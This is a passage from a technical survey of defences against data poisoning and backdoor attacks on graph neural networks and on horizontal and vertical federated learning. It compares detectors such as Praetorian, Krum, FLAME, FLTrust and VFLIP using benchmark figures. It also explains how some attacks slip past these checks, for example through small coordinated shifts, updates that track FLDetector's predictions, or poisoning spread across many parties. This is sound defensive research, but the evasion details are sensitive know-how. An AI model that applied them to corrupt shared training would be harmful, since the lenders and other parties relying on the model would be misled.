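Detectors published in 2026 try to measure properties that an attacker cannot easily give up. Praetorian, a defence by Yang, Tang and colleagues, relies on the fact that a trigger has to outweigh the genuine evidence about its target. To do this, either a few trigger nodes must each have a large influence, or several must have a large combined influence. Praetorian scores each node for both possibilities.

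Praetorian measures a node's influence by hiding its features and recording how much the predictions for its neighbours change. One measure it uses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p and q are the predicted probabilities before and after. Suppose a model gives a customer a 95% chance of repaying, and this falls to 20% when one friend's features are hidden. The divergence is 1.34, whereas a fall to 93% would give only 0.003.

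Praetorian measures joint patterns by hiding a node's features and trying to predict them from the rest of the graph. An unusually small error is suspicious because triggers repeat a pattern that a model can easily memorise. They are therefore often more predictable than real data, even when each node looks normal.

The next table shows the share of poisoned papers that each score found by itself on OGB-arxiv.

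| Attack | Influence only | Predictability only |
|---|---|---|
| GTA | 88.7% | 0% |
| UGBA | 0% | 91.0% |
| DPGBA | 0% | 86.6% |

The two scores overlapped more on smaller graphs. On Cora, either could be used alone to find at least 80% of the papers that DPGBA had poisoned. Across four attacks and four graphs, the full defence reduced the attacks' average success rate from 85.0% to 0.55%. About 98.5% of the nodes it flagged were poisoned. On graphs without an attack, it flagged no nodes in two cases and an average of two or three in the others.

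When Yang, Tang and colleagues deleted the nodes flagged as poisoned and retrained the model normally, the attack's average success rate was still 66.1%. One likely reason is that a realistic trigger contains features typical of the target class, so even a model trained on a cleaned graph can misclassify nodes that carry it. To remove the backdoor, they had to train the model explicitly not to associate the flagged nodes with the target class.

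The number of poisoned nodes mattered only when the attack was already hard to detect. Yang, Tang and colleagues compared the ordinary version of DPGBA, which uses three-node triggers, with a subtler version that uses one-node triggers and poisons only nodes that already belong to the target class, so it does not need to change any labels.

| Poisoned nodes | Found, ordinary version | Found, fainter version | Fainter version's success after defence |
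|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 28% | 18.1% |
| 20 | 100% | 33% | 15.8% |
| 40 | 100% | 60.5% | 0.4% |
| 80 | 100% | 81% | 0% |
| 160 | 99% | 89.9% | 0% |

Reducing the ordinary attack from 160 poisoned nodes to 10 did not make it harder to detect, but the same reduction hid most of the fainter attack. However, with 10 poisoned nodes and no defence, the fainter attack succeeded on only 53.7% of targets, compared with 92.4% for the ordinary one. Praetorian treats isolated suspicious nodes as noise, which keeps false alarms rare but could cause it to miss very small attacks.

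Pan and Chen (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, instead look for nodes that do not fit their neighbourhood, using a measure much like the homophily test described earlier. Their comparison includes SPEAR, an attack that changes features but no edges. On OGB-arxiv, SPEAR changes five of the 128 features of each poisoned paper. The table gives the average similarity on that graph.

| Attack | Untampered papers | Poisoned papers | Trigger papers |
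|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 0.83 | 0.58 | −0.10 |
| UGBA | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| DPGBA | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| SPEAR | 0.81 | 0.09 | – |

SPEAR makes few changes to each paper, but they almost eliminate the paper's similarity to its neighbours. Pruning edges hardly affected this attack, which still succeeded on 98.9% of targets, but Pan and Chen's defence reduced that to zero. The difference in similarity was smaller on Flickr, a graph of images, where SPEAR's poisoned nodes averaged 0.31 and untampered nodes 0.32.

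The defence flags the 3% of nodes with the largest reconstruction errors. On OGB-arxiv, these included all the papers SPEAR had poisoned and 86% of those DPGBA had poisoned. But 3% of the training graph is about 4,100 papers, and SPEAR had poisoned only 565, so roughly six out of seven flags were wrong. Pan and Chen allow for this by weighting suspicious papers in training according to how suspicious they are.

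Pan and Chen's method treats a large reconstruction error as suspicious, while Praetorian treats a small one as suspicious. Both can detect DPGBA because they measure different errors. Pan and Chen's error includes the mismatch between a node and its neighbours, whereas Praetorian's score depends on how well a model can predict the node from its surroundings. A trigger can differ from its neighbours in the same way every time, so a model can predict it despite the mismatch.

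### The position of attack edges

Attack edges can also stand out because of their position in the graph. Edge betweenness measures the share of shortest paths that run along an edge, so a bridge between two communities has a high value. Wu and colleagues found that edges altered by Metattack had, on average, almost three times the betweenness of untouched edges, and those altered by Nettack had about five times as much.

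Edges altered at random also scored about twice as high as untouched ones. A random link often creates a shortcut between distant parts of a graph, so some of the excess comes from breaking the normal pattern of connections rather than from choosing harmful edges. A few extreme edges can also raise the average, and a test based on it would then miss most of the others.

Other attacks do not show this trait. In *Adversarial Attack on Network Embeddings via Supervised Network Poisoning* (2021), the edges from an attack on Cora had almost the same distribution of betweenness as the rest of the graph. Results also conflict on how many neighbours the affected nodes have. Wu and colleagues found that altered edges involved nodes with more neighbours than usual. In *GUARD* (2022), however, three other attacks tended to link their targets to nodes with few neighbours, and almost half of the nodes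 they linked to had fewer than two.

Dissimilar features may be a more dependable sign on citation graphs, as the earlier edge-scoring results suggested. *Sparse but Strong* (2023) found that PGD tends to link papers with very different features in Citeseer, which is why pruning edges between dissimilar papers can help. A review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), found that attackers add edges more often than they delete them, and that the deleted edges tend to join similar nodes of the same class. The clustering coefficient of the whole graph also fell as the attacks grew, so an attack may be detectable from graph-wide statistics as well as from single edges.

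### Few, individually ordinary and jointly ordinary

A small set of changes can still stand out, and changes that look ordinary individually can be unusual as a group. GTA's 120 fake papers in PubMed were few, but each was an outlier. The 100 poisoned images in the 2019 experiment were a large share of their class, but the spectral test showed nothing unusual about them, individually or as a group.

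Fake accounts that all have the same number of friends look suspicious as a group, even if each one looks ordinary. Fang, Wen and colleagues (2022) point out in *GANI* that attacks that add nodes often give every new node the average number of neighbours. They argue that this would be easy to detect, although they did not test a detector. Suppose a fifth of a social network's genuine customers have exactly four friends. One new account with four friends would be unremarkable, but the chance that ten genuine customers chosen independently all have four friends is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

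Fang and colleagues vary the number of neighbours each new node has in their own attack, and the degree distribution stays close to the original. It still changes slightly, because the new nodes tend to attach to nodes with few neighbours, which leaves fewer such nodes in the graph. Altered edges can also form suspicious groups. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021), which studied models that classify whole graphs, the altered edges tended to be close together and often shared a node.

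The false friends at the start of this section also look different as a group. Each of the four differs from the existing average by only 2 standard deviations. But the average of four independent genuine values has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the group's average is 4 standard deviations out. For k false friends, the group differs by

δ√k = (4 + k)/√k

standard deviations. This is smallest when k = 4, so adding more false friends, each with a smaller difference, cannot bring the group below 4. Real customers' friends tend to resemble one another, however, so their average varies more than this calculation assumes. The lender also does not know which friends to group together, and trying many combinations would require a higher threshold, as with higher criticism.

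## What a server checks in the model updates it receives

Outlier tests on customers or edges require access to the data. In horizontal federated learning, the server receives only each party's model update, so it has to use that update to check whether the party tampered with its records.

### From edited records to an update

The effect of an edited record on an update depends on how wrong the model is about that record. Take a credit model that gives each customer a probability p of repaying. Let x be the customer's features and let y be 1 if the customer repaid and 0 if not. One training step on this record changes the weights by

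Δw = η (y − p) x,

where η is the step size. Suppose a lender has 1,000 similar customers who all repaid, and the model already gives each of them a 98% chance. Each record then pushes the weights with a force of 0.02. If the lender falsely relabels 20 customers as defaulters, each of those records pushes with a force of 0.98 in the opposite direction. The 980 honest records add up to 19.6 and so do the 20 false ones, so changing 2% of the labels cancels the whole update. Early in training, when the model gives everyone a 50% chance, the same 20 labels contribute a force of 10 against 490.

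A very large edit to the training data can produce an ordinary update. If the lender replaces its entire customer table with one copied from another bank, every record is false, but the update is one an honest bank would have sent. In an attack called Mimic, the dishonest parties copy an honest party's update, which gives that party's data too much weight. Mimic did little damage in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Averaged over all the defences, it lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.7% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and from 71.2% to 65.5% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

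An attacker can also multiply its update without changing its data. If the server averages updates from five lenders and one lender multiplies its update by five, that update moves the model as far as if all five had sent the original.

### Four updates from four lenders

A model with two parameters is enough to show what the main checks measure. Lenders A, B and C are honest, but C lends mostly to farmers, whose income arrives once a year, so its update differs from A's and B's. Lender D is dishonest and pushes the second parameter the wrong way.

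| Lender | Update | Length | Cosine with the average | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3.16 | 0.99 | 1 |
| B | (3, 2) | 3.61 | 0.99 | 1 |
| C, honest but unusual | (1, 3) | 3.16 | 0.71 | 5 |
| D, malicious | (3, −1) | 3.16 | 0.71 | 4 |

The length, or norm, of D's update is √(3² + 1²), or 3.16. The average of the four updates is (2.5, 1.25), and the cosine shows how closely each update's direction matches it. The Krum score of update i is

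s(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to i,

where n is the number of updates and f is the number of malicious ones the server expects. Here n is 4 and f is 1, so only the nearest neighbour counts. D's nearest neighbour is A, at a squared distance of 4, and C's is B, at 5.

C and D have the same length and the same cosine, and Krum finds C more suspicious. A server that discarded the update with the highest Krum score would exclude the honest lender and keep the attacker. (Krum's guarantee requires n to be more than 2f + 2, so a real server would need at least five lenders to protect itself against one attacker.)

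The honest lenders' average is (2.33, 2), and D's update lies 3.07 away from it. This distance, the update deviation, would be the most useful number, but the server can't calculate it without knowing which lenders are honest.

### Length, distance and middle values

Norm clipping shortens any update longer than a limit M:

Δ′ = Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M).

Suppose D multiplies its update by 10 and sends (30, −10). The plain average moves to (9.25, −1). With M = 3.5, clipping reduces D's update to (3.3, −1.1), close to the original (3, −1). Clipping helps when an attacker needs a long update, but it does nothing about a modest one sent in every round.

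Krum uses only the update with the lowest score, while its variant Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates. Both rely on honest updates being close together and malicious ones being farther away.

Two other rules treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter, and the trimmed mean sorts the values, drops a fraction β at each end and averages what remains:

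median: g[j] = median(g₁[j], …, gₙ[j])

trimmed mean: g[j] = average of the middle (1 − 2β)n values of g₁[j], …, gₙ[j].

For the four lenders, the median is (3, 1.5), and it doesn't change when D multiplies its update by 10. However, it is 0.83 from the average of the honest updates, farther than the plain average of the four original updates, which is 0.77 away. This is because C, like D, has little effect on the median.

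In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested these rules against backdoors. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 parties, 10 of them malicious, and the server chose 10 parties at random for each round. In one attack, the malicious parties sent greatly enlarged updates in a single round. In the other, which lasted 300 rounds, they sent updates of normal scale whenever the server chose them. The table shows how often the backdoor worked.

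| Rule | One round, enlarged updates | 300 rounds, normal scale |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.4% | 58.2% |
| Norm clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% |
| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% |

Clipping stopped the enlarged updates completely and had little effect on the patient attack. Krum stopped the patient attack but had little effect on the enlarged updates. These got low Krum scores because they were close to one another, even though they were far from the honest ones. The trimmed mean made the patient attack more successful than it was with no defence, perhaps because the extreme values it dropped came mostly from honest parties.

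Medians and distances are also weak against a small shift in every parameter. Suppose honest updates vary around their average with a standard deviation of σ in each of d parameters. A typical honest update lies about σ√d from the average. An update shifted by σ in every parameter is about the same distance away, so it doesn't stand out. Honest deviations mostly cancel when the server averages the updates, but if 10 of 100 parties shift every parameter by σ in the same direction, they move the average by 0.1σ in each parameter, and they can do so again in the next round.

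An attack called "A Little Is Enough" relies on small shifts that can evade these checks. Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on unevenly divided MNIST data from 93.7% to 31.6%, averaged over the defences. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 63.0% to 57.7%, because the attack's formula made the shift too small to do much harm.

Recent attacks often concentrate their changes in a few parameters, because many checks summarise the whole update in a single number.

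### Direction, likeness and signs

FLAME calculates the cosine between every pair of updates, groups updates that point in similar directions, and keeps the largest group. It then clips the updates it kept to their median length and adds random noise to the combined model. The method assumes that most parties are honest and that honest updates point roughly the same way. In the example, C's closest match is B, with a cosine of 0.79, and D's is A, with 0.80. Any cut-off loose enough to link C to the group would also link D to it.

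FoolsGold looks for updates that are too similar. It assumes that honest parties have different data, while one attacker who controls several parties will send nearly the same update from each. If Hᵢ is the sum of party i's updates so far, the basic weight is

wᵢ = 1 − max over j of cos(Hᵢ, Hⱼ),

which the full method then adjusts and rescales. (Researchers have also applied FoolsGold to vertical learning.) After one round, lenders A and B would each get a weight of about 0.04 because they resemble each other. D would get 0.20, since it has no accomplice to resemble. The assumption can therefore fail badly when honest parties have similar data. When Dao and colleagues trained a model with FoolsGold and no attackers, it reached an accuracy of 10.2%, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging.

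Signs are the only feature in the example that clearly sets D apart, because D's is the only update with a negative entry. SignGuard uses this kind of evidence. It first rejects updates whose length is far from the median length. It then takes a random sample of parameters, calculates for each party statistics such as

share of positive entries = (number of entries above 0) / (number sampled),

and keeps the largest group of parties with similar statistics. It assumes that tampering changes the balance of signs. But the balance does not show which entries are positive. An update with the signs (+, +, −, −) and one with (−, −, +, +) have the same balance and point in opposite directions.

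Robust Learning Rate avoids this problem by counting the signs of the updates separately for each parameter. Where too few parties agree on the direction, the server moves the parameter the opposite way. Dao and colleagues tested this on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, and it cut the success rate of a simple backdoor from 65.2% to 0.2%. However, a model trained with it reached only 27.9% accuracy even with no attackers.

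### Consistency over rounds and changes in the output layer

FLDetector predicts each party's next update from its last one. If a party sent the gradient g in the previous round, and the model's parameters θ have since moved, the prediction is

ĝₜ = gₜ₋₁ + H (θₜ − θₜ₋₁),

where H is an estimate of how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. For a single parameter, let the last gradient be 4, H be 0.5 and the movement be −2. The server then expects 3. A party that sends 3.1 is off by 0.1, and one that sends −3 is off by 6. The server averages these errors over several rounds, divides the parties into two groups and removes the group with the larger errors.

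FLDetector needs the same parties to take part regularly, which banks might do but phones generally don't. It also assumes that malicious updates are erratic. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 20% malicious parties. FLDetector identified every party correctly on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing pictures, but it missed every malicious party on FEMNIST. Khan and colleagues explain that honest updates vary widely on FEMNIST because the writers differ so much, so malicious updates can fall among them. They also built an attack that kept its updates close to FLDetector's predictions, and some or all of the malicious parties escaped detection in all but one setting.

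DeepSight examines the output layer, the last set of weights before the prediction, because it contains traces of the labels a party trained on. Each class has its own output, with a bias b and weights w. DeepSight measures how much of the layer's change belongs to class c:

share(c) = E(c)² / Σ E(k)², where E(c) = |Δb_c| + Σ |Δw_c|.

A party that trained mostly on poisoned examples with a single target label noticeably changes fewer of the model's outputs than a party with examples of many classes. DeepSight marks a party as suspicious if unusually few outputs account for large shares of the change in its update. It also groups parties whose models are similar and discards groups that contain many suspicious parties.

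An honest party whose data come from one or two classes produces the same pattern. This probably explains why, in tests by Dao and colleagues, DeepSight caught 93.7% of malicious updates from a simple backdoor attack on FEMNIST but 10.4% on CIFAR-10. Each writer in FEMNIST has used many characters, while the researchers gave the parties in the CIFAR-10 test lopsided mixes of classes.

### Comparison with trusted data

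With a small dataset that it trusts, the server can calculate an update of its own, g₀, and compare the others with it. FLTrust gives party i the trust score

Sᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)),

scales every update to the length of g₀, and takes an average weighted by the scores. If g₀ is (2, 2), lenders A and C both score 0.89, B scores 0.98 and D scores 0.45. C is no longer under suspicion, and D's share of the total weight falls from 25% to 14%.

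The result depends on whose records the server has. If its trusted sample contains almost no farmers, g₀ might be (3, 0.5), which gives D a score of 0.88 and C a score of 0.47. Dao and colleagues consider the whole approach unrealistic, because federated learning exists to avoid giving the server data.

A server with trusted data can also measure the model's loss with and without each update and reject the updates that increase the loss most. This works against attacks on overall accuracy, but a backdoor can pass this check just as it passes an ordinary accuracy test.

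*GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) relies on an initial period without attacks instead of trusted data. During these first rounds, the server learns how similar honest updates normally are to one another. It then rejects later updates that fall outside that range. If an attacker were present from the start, their updates would help set the range.

### Honest parties with unusual data

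Lender C illustrates a general difficulty. The server is meant to detect updates that came from false records, but it can only measure whether an update is unusual, and honest parties with unusual customers also send unusual updates. If the server loosens its limits to accept those updates, attackers can also send updates that are further from normal without being rejected.

Researchers usually create uneven data by drawing each party's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. The smaller α is, the more the mixes differ. Khan and colleagues varied α on the clothing pictures, using a trimmed mean. When nobody attacked, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced accuracy from 88% to 86%. When 20% of the parties were malicious, the same change reduced accuracy from 80% to 59%, and a stronger attack brought it down to 51%.

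Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST. With evenly divided data, accuracy across eight attacks averaged 91.9% with the median and 94.4% with FLAME. With uneven data (α = 0.5), these averages fell to 52.3% and 55.0%. Accuracy with DnC, which applies the spectral test described earlier to updates instead of images, fell from 95.1% to 66.1%. With FLTrust, it fell only from 95.4% to 88.3%, probably because FLTrust compares each update with a fixed reference instead of the other parties' updates.

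The next table gives detection rates for four detectors that Dao and colleagues tested against a simple backdoor. The last column comes from rounds with no malicious party.

| Detector | Malicious updates caught, CIFAR-10 | Flags that were correct, CIFAR-10 | Malicious updates caught, FEMNIST | Flags that were correct, FEMNIST | Honest updates flagged without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
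| FLAME | 11.5% | 4.1% | 69.4% | 13.5% | 39.3% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 6.7% | 93.7% | 58.1% | 25.6% |
| FLDetector | 20.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 10.6% | 5% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 26.3% | 26.3% | 0.0% |

On CIFAR-10, rounds with any malicious parties had about 1.5 of them on average among ten participants. If FLAME had discarded updates at random, about 15% of those discarded would have been malicious, but only 4.1% were. By FLAME's measure, malicious updates looked more normal than honest ones. By a rough calculation from these figures, FLAME discarded nearly half the honest updates in such rounds but only about one in nine malicious ones, which raised the malicious share of the remaining updates from 15% to about 23%. The backdoor worked 84.2% of the time with FLAME and 58.2% without it.

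Multi-Krum's results look better than they would in practice because Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round. It flagged exactly that many, so it could not raise a false alarm when the number was zero. A real server would have to guess the number, and if it guessed two in every round, it would discard two honest updates whenever nobody attacked.

A detector can also catch nearly all malicious updates because it flags nearly every update, including honest ones. BackdoorIndicator, which tests models on unusual data, caught at least 99% of malicious updates in some CIFAR-10 tests, but it also flagged 99.1% of honest updates when there was no attack.

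Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, found a way to tell backdoored models from honest ones trained on unusual data. They studied learning without a server, in which each party exchanges models with a few neighbours. Each party tries to reconstruct a trigger from every model it receives by searching for a small patch that makes the model choose one particular class. If an honest party's data come mostly from one class, its model favours that class, so the search often finds a patch even though there is no backdoor.

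With 2 attackers among 16 parties, rejecting every model with such a patch removed 43.5% of all models when the CIFAR-10 data were evenly divided. When the division was very uneven (α = 0.25), it removed 82%, although the attackers sent about an eighth of the models. The backdoor almost disappeared, but accuracy was 13 percentage points lower than with a perfect filter.

The solution was to ask the sender's other neighbours which patches they had reconstructed. They all reconstruct roughly the same patch if there is a real backdoor, but otherwise each patch depends on the neighbour's own data, so the patches look random and unrelated. Requiring agreement cut the share of rejected models from 82% to 14%. The backdoor's success rate was 6.9%, compared with 78.0% without a defence and 17.8% with Multi-Krum. Accuracy was 45.6%, within 3 points of the perfect filter's. The method assumes that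 the trigger is a compact patch and that each party has enough honest neighbours. It works because several parties examine the same model using different data, which a single server cannot do.

### What the benchmarks found

Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences in 2,040 settings, with all parties taking part in every round. The next table gives averages for MNIST. A better defence keeps accuracy higher under the eight attacks meant to ruin the model, and keeps the success rate lower for the seven meant to cause particular errors.

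| Rule | Accuracy under eight disruptive attacks | Success of seven targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 76.7% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 29.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 69.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 42.4% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 75.6% |
| FoolsGold | 70.3% | 47.9% |
| SignGuard | 74.2% | 33.6% |
| DeepSight | 66.3% | 35.7% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 22.2% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 18.8% |

Krum was among the better defences against targeted attacks, but using it against disruption was worse than using no defence. Norm clipping was almost useless against targeted attacks, though it was one of the best defences against disruption. FLTrust did best against both, with the advantage of having clean data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust when the parties' data are uneven.

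Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, recorded the share of malicious updates that each defence let through. They used 100 parties with uneven data, 4 of them malicious, and chose 10 at random for each round. The figures below are for CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Malicious updates admitted | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 5.2% | 9.4% |
| FLAME | 21.8% | 27.7% |
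| FLTrust | 63.5% | 20.6% |
| Clipping with noise | 100% | 71.5% |

FLTrust accepted almost three times as many malicious updates as FLAME, but the backdoor worked less often under FLTrust because it gives suspicious updates less weight instead of excluding them. The number of malicious updates that pass a check is therefore a poor measure of the harm they do.

An attack can also succeed when the server catches most of its malicious updates. Dao and colleagues tested IBA, an attack that trains a program to design its triggers. Multi-Krum caught 81.8% of its malicious updates on CIFAR-10, but the attack still succeeded every time. The triggers fooled the model on up to 60% of test images before any poisoning began, so part of the attack was test-time manipulation, which no check on updates can prevent.

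FLAME stopped 78% of malicious updates in the experiments by Lian and colleagues and 11.5% in those by Dao and colleagues. Both used CIFAR-10, the same kind of network, 100 parties and the same value of α. FLAME stopped a larger share in Lian and colleagues' experiments even though the attackers there altered fewer images, 5 in each batch of 64 instead of 20. Those attackers trained for six passes over their data in each round, while the honest parties trained for two, which probably made the attackers' updates stand out. The two versions of FLAME may also have differed.

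Lian and colleagues also tested whether spreading the tampering more thinly helps an attacker hide. In the ordinary attack, all four malicious parties used a trigger of four small bars. In the divided version, each used only one bar, so every poisoned image had a quarter as many altered pixels. Dividing the trigger gave the attacker little or no help against the filters. On CIFAR-10, FLAME admitted 16.6% of the divided attack's updates, compared with 21.8% for the ordinary one, and FLTrust admitted 58.2% compared with 63.5%. On MNIST, FLAME admitted slightly more of the divided updates, 23.1% against 19.6%. The number of malicious parties mattered more. Without a defence, going from one to four raised the backdoor's success in every run of the main experiment, by between 7.5 and 64.6 percentage points on average, depending on the setting.

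### Faults in the evaluations

Many published tests make the checks look better than they are. Khan and colleagues examined 50 papers on defences and found that:

- about 30% tested only on MNIST, which is easy to defend;
- about half used evenly divided data;
- about 40% used a slow training method that gives attackers more rounds to work in;
- about 40% used only simple attacks, such as random noise;
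- 24% tested the case of very many parties, such as phones;
- 4% reported results for individual parties.

The slow training method makes a defence look worse, but most of the other choices make it look better. The attack that barely affected accuracy on MNIST lowered it by up to 50% on CIFAR-10 when the server used a trimmed mean and 20% of the parties were malicious.

The assumed number of attackers can also be unrealistic. Khan and colleagues simulated learning across more than 300,000 users of the programming site Stack Overflow. If 20% were malicious, the attacker would have to control over 60,000 devices. When fewer than 2% were malicious, the attack had no effect even on a plain average. In a consortium of five lenders, however, a single dishonest member makes up 20% of the participants.

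Dao and colleagues found errors in the code for several attack papers. Most attacks added the trigger after preprocessing, although a real attacker has to add it to the original image. One attack, A3FL, allowed pixel values that cannot occur, and it became much weaker when they corrected this. The code for another, 3DFed, included a faulty version of the DeepSight detector that was much worse at finding malicious updates.

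Papers often leave out experimental details too. Lian and colleagues checked 15 papers that test the divided-trigger attack. Four did not say how many parties carried it out, and eight did not say whether those parties took part in every round or only when the server happened to choose them.

### What secure aggregation hides

All the checks on individual updates require the server to see each update. That is a privacy risk, because an update can reveal enough to reconstruct some of the records used to compute it. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates.

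In a simple version, lenders A and B agree on a secret random vector, such as (50, −20). A adds it to its update of (3, 1) and sends (53, −19). B subtracts it from its update of (3, 2) and sends (−47, 22). Each message looks meaningless, but their sum is (6, 3), the same as the sum of the original updates. If all four lenders hide their updates this way, the server can work out only the total, (10, 5). It cannot calculate a length, a cosine or a Krum score for any lender, so if D multiplied its update by 10, the server could not tell who had done it.

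The server can still test the combined model on held-out data, though this test has the weaknesses already described. The parties could also run a rule such as Krum on the encrypted updates, but Wang, Pan and Yao (2026) warn in *FedFG* that cryptographic protection can require a prohibitive amount of computation.

In one proposed compromise, each party keeps the part of the model that processes its raw data and sends the server only the final classifier and a generator, a small model that produces artificial examples of the features the classifier uses. The server runs every party's classifier on artificial examples, then compares their accuracy and how far their predictions differ. It can then reject a party whose results are unusual without seeing a full update or a real record. This test might still miss a backdoor, since the artificial examples would have to include something like the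 trigger to reveal it.

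## What can be checked when each party holds different features

In vertical learning, the lender receives one embedding per customer from each party. Whether the shop edits one purchase figure or seventy, the lender still gets a single embedding, somewhat different from the unedited one, so it cannot count the edits. It also cannot judge the shop's embedding by comparing it with the social network's embedding for the same customer.

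That comparison fails because the numbers in an embedding have no fixed meaning. Suppose the shop sends (2, 0) for a customer, and the top model gives the shop's two numbers weights of 1 and 3. The shop then adds 2 to the customer's score. Training could just as easily have put the same information in the opposite order, so that the shop sends (0, 2), the weights are 3 and 1, and the shop still adds 2. The two embeddings have a cosine of 0 but lead to the same prediction. Krum and FLAME rely on honest parties sending similar vectors, but here honest vectors can point in any direction. *VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a main reason why defences for horizontal learning do not carry over. *RVFR* (Liu, Xie and colleagues) describes it as a lack of clear redundancy among the parties.

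The lender can still check:

- whether a party's embedding for a customer looks odd beside those the same party sends for similar customers;
- whether the embedding fits what the other parties send about that customer;
- how heavily the top model relies on each party;
- how often, and when, a party asks the model for predictions.

### One party's embeddings

The lender knows who repaid, so it can sort the shop's embeddings by outcome and look for outliers within each group. *BadVFL* (2023) tried this on small photographs split between two parties, one of them malicious. The check was effective overall and reduced accuracy only slightly, but it needed too much computation for a server with limited resources. *A GAN-based data poisoning framework against anomaly detection in vertical federated learning* (2024) describes a version that uses an autoencoder and sets a separate limit on the reconstruction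 error for each label.

An autoencoder can learn to treat poisoned records as normal if its training data contains enough of them. The survey *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability* (2024) warns that such a filter may work poorly when a large share of the data is poisoned. An attacker who alters many records in the same way could then be harder to detect than one who alters a few. Sorting records by outcome is possible only during training, because a new applicant has no outcome yet.

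Some hostile embeddings are not outliers. *HASSLE* (2025), which describes an attack on vertical learning, measured the attack's embeddings by reconstruction error and by Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a vector lies from the average in units of the normal variation in each direction. In the first round of the attack, when the hostile embeddings deviated most, even the most extreme scored less than one standard deviation above the average for all embeddings. If honest scores follow a bell curve, a threshold low enough to catch that embedding would also flag at least 16% of honest customers.

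### Agreement between the parties

The shop and the social network hold different but related facts about a customer. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *VFedAD*, give the example of a man with diabetes, who has abnormal blood sugar in a hospital's records and probably buys fewer sweets in a supermarket's. Tampering with either record weakens the connection between them.

They express the connection as mutual information, which is how much one party's data reveals about the other's. In their simplified model, each party's data identifies a customer's class perfectly, so the mutual information is

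MI = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of customers in class i. For two equal classes this is 1 bit. If the shop replaces 10% of its records with noise, their formula gives 0.9 bits. If it shuffles 10% of its records among customers instead, the result is 0.71 bits. Shuffling does more damage because noise is recognisable as noise, while a shuffled record looks genuine and points to the wrong class.

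With only 1% of the records altered, the figures are 0.99 and 0.95 bits. A lender that had never seen the clean data would have no reason to think anything was missing. VFedAD therefore scores each customer separately. It trains models to predict one party's vector from another's, then adds the sum of their errors to the squared distances between the customer's combined vector and its five nearest neighbours. With six parties, predicting each party's vector from every other party's would take 30 models, so Lai and colleagues arrange the parties in a ring and use six.

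The test used three sets of images and treated different kinds of visual measurement, such as colour and texture, as different parties' features. The table gives the AUROC for separating tampered items from untampered ones, and then the accuracy of a vertical model when 15% of the items were tampered with.

| Images | AUROC | No filter | Filter removes 5% | Filter removes 15% | No tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
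| MSRC-v1 | 0.967 | 80.7% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 94.3% |
| AWA-10 | 0.912 | 36.7% | 39.6% | 43.7% | 44.0% |
| Caltech-7 | 0.957 | 92.0% | 92.3% | 97.5% | 98.0% |

The best results came from removing exactly as many items as the attacker had altered, a number that a real lender would have to guess. Lai and colleagues also measured accuracy only on the items that remained, so some of the gain may come from discarding difficult cases. The tampering was also crude, replacing a party's whole record with noise, another customer's record or features typical of another class. An edit that leaves the record indicating the same class would not change the mutual information in their model, and they did not test one.

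### Voting on each embedding

Cho and colleagues use agreement between parties to catch backdoors when the model makes predictions. After training, the server trains an autoencoder to rebuild any party's embedding from any other's. If ĥ(j→i) is party i's embedding as rebuilt from party j's, the suspicion score is

s(j→i) = ‖ĥ(j→i) − hᵢ‖.

A score more than about two standard deviations above the training average counts as a vote against party i. If the votes exceed half the number of parties, the server discards party i's embedding. It then rebuilds all the embeddings from those that remain and uses the rebuilt versions to make its prediction.

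Suppose the lender, the shop and the social network each supply an embedding for an applicant who is a bad risk, and the shop adds its trigger. The lender's data and the network's data both suggest that the shop's embedding should look like a defaulter's. It doesn't, so the shop gets votes against it from two of the three parties, and the server discards its embedding. The shop's embedding also predicts the other two poorly, but that puts only one vote against each of them, so the server keeps them.

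This works because the shop cannot change the lender's labels. During training it can attach the trigger only to customers who repaid, so the trigger always appears beside other signs of a good borrower. When the shop later attaches it to a customer who is a bad risk, the trigger appears with features it was never paired with in training.

The next table shows some results with four parties, one of them malicious. The attacker knew the training labels and placed its trigger either in its data or directly in its embeddings. The NUS-WIDE dataset contains photographs with text tags, and the Bank Marketing dataset contains customer records.

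| Data | Trigger in | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, VFLIP | Success, no defence | Success, VFLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | data | 76.9% | 75.5% | 97.5% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | embeddings | 75.5% | 73.9% | 99.8% | 2.8% |
| NUS-WIDE | data | 82.8% | 79.9% | 100.0% | 12.5% |
| NUS-WIDE | embeddings | 82.4% | 80.5% | 100.0% | 6.3% |
| Bank Marketing | data | 93.5% | 91.8% | 92.1% | 12.5% |
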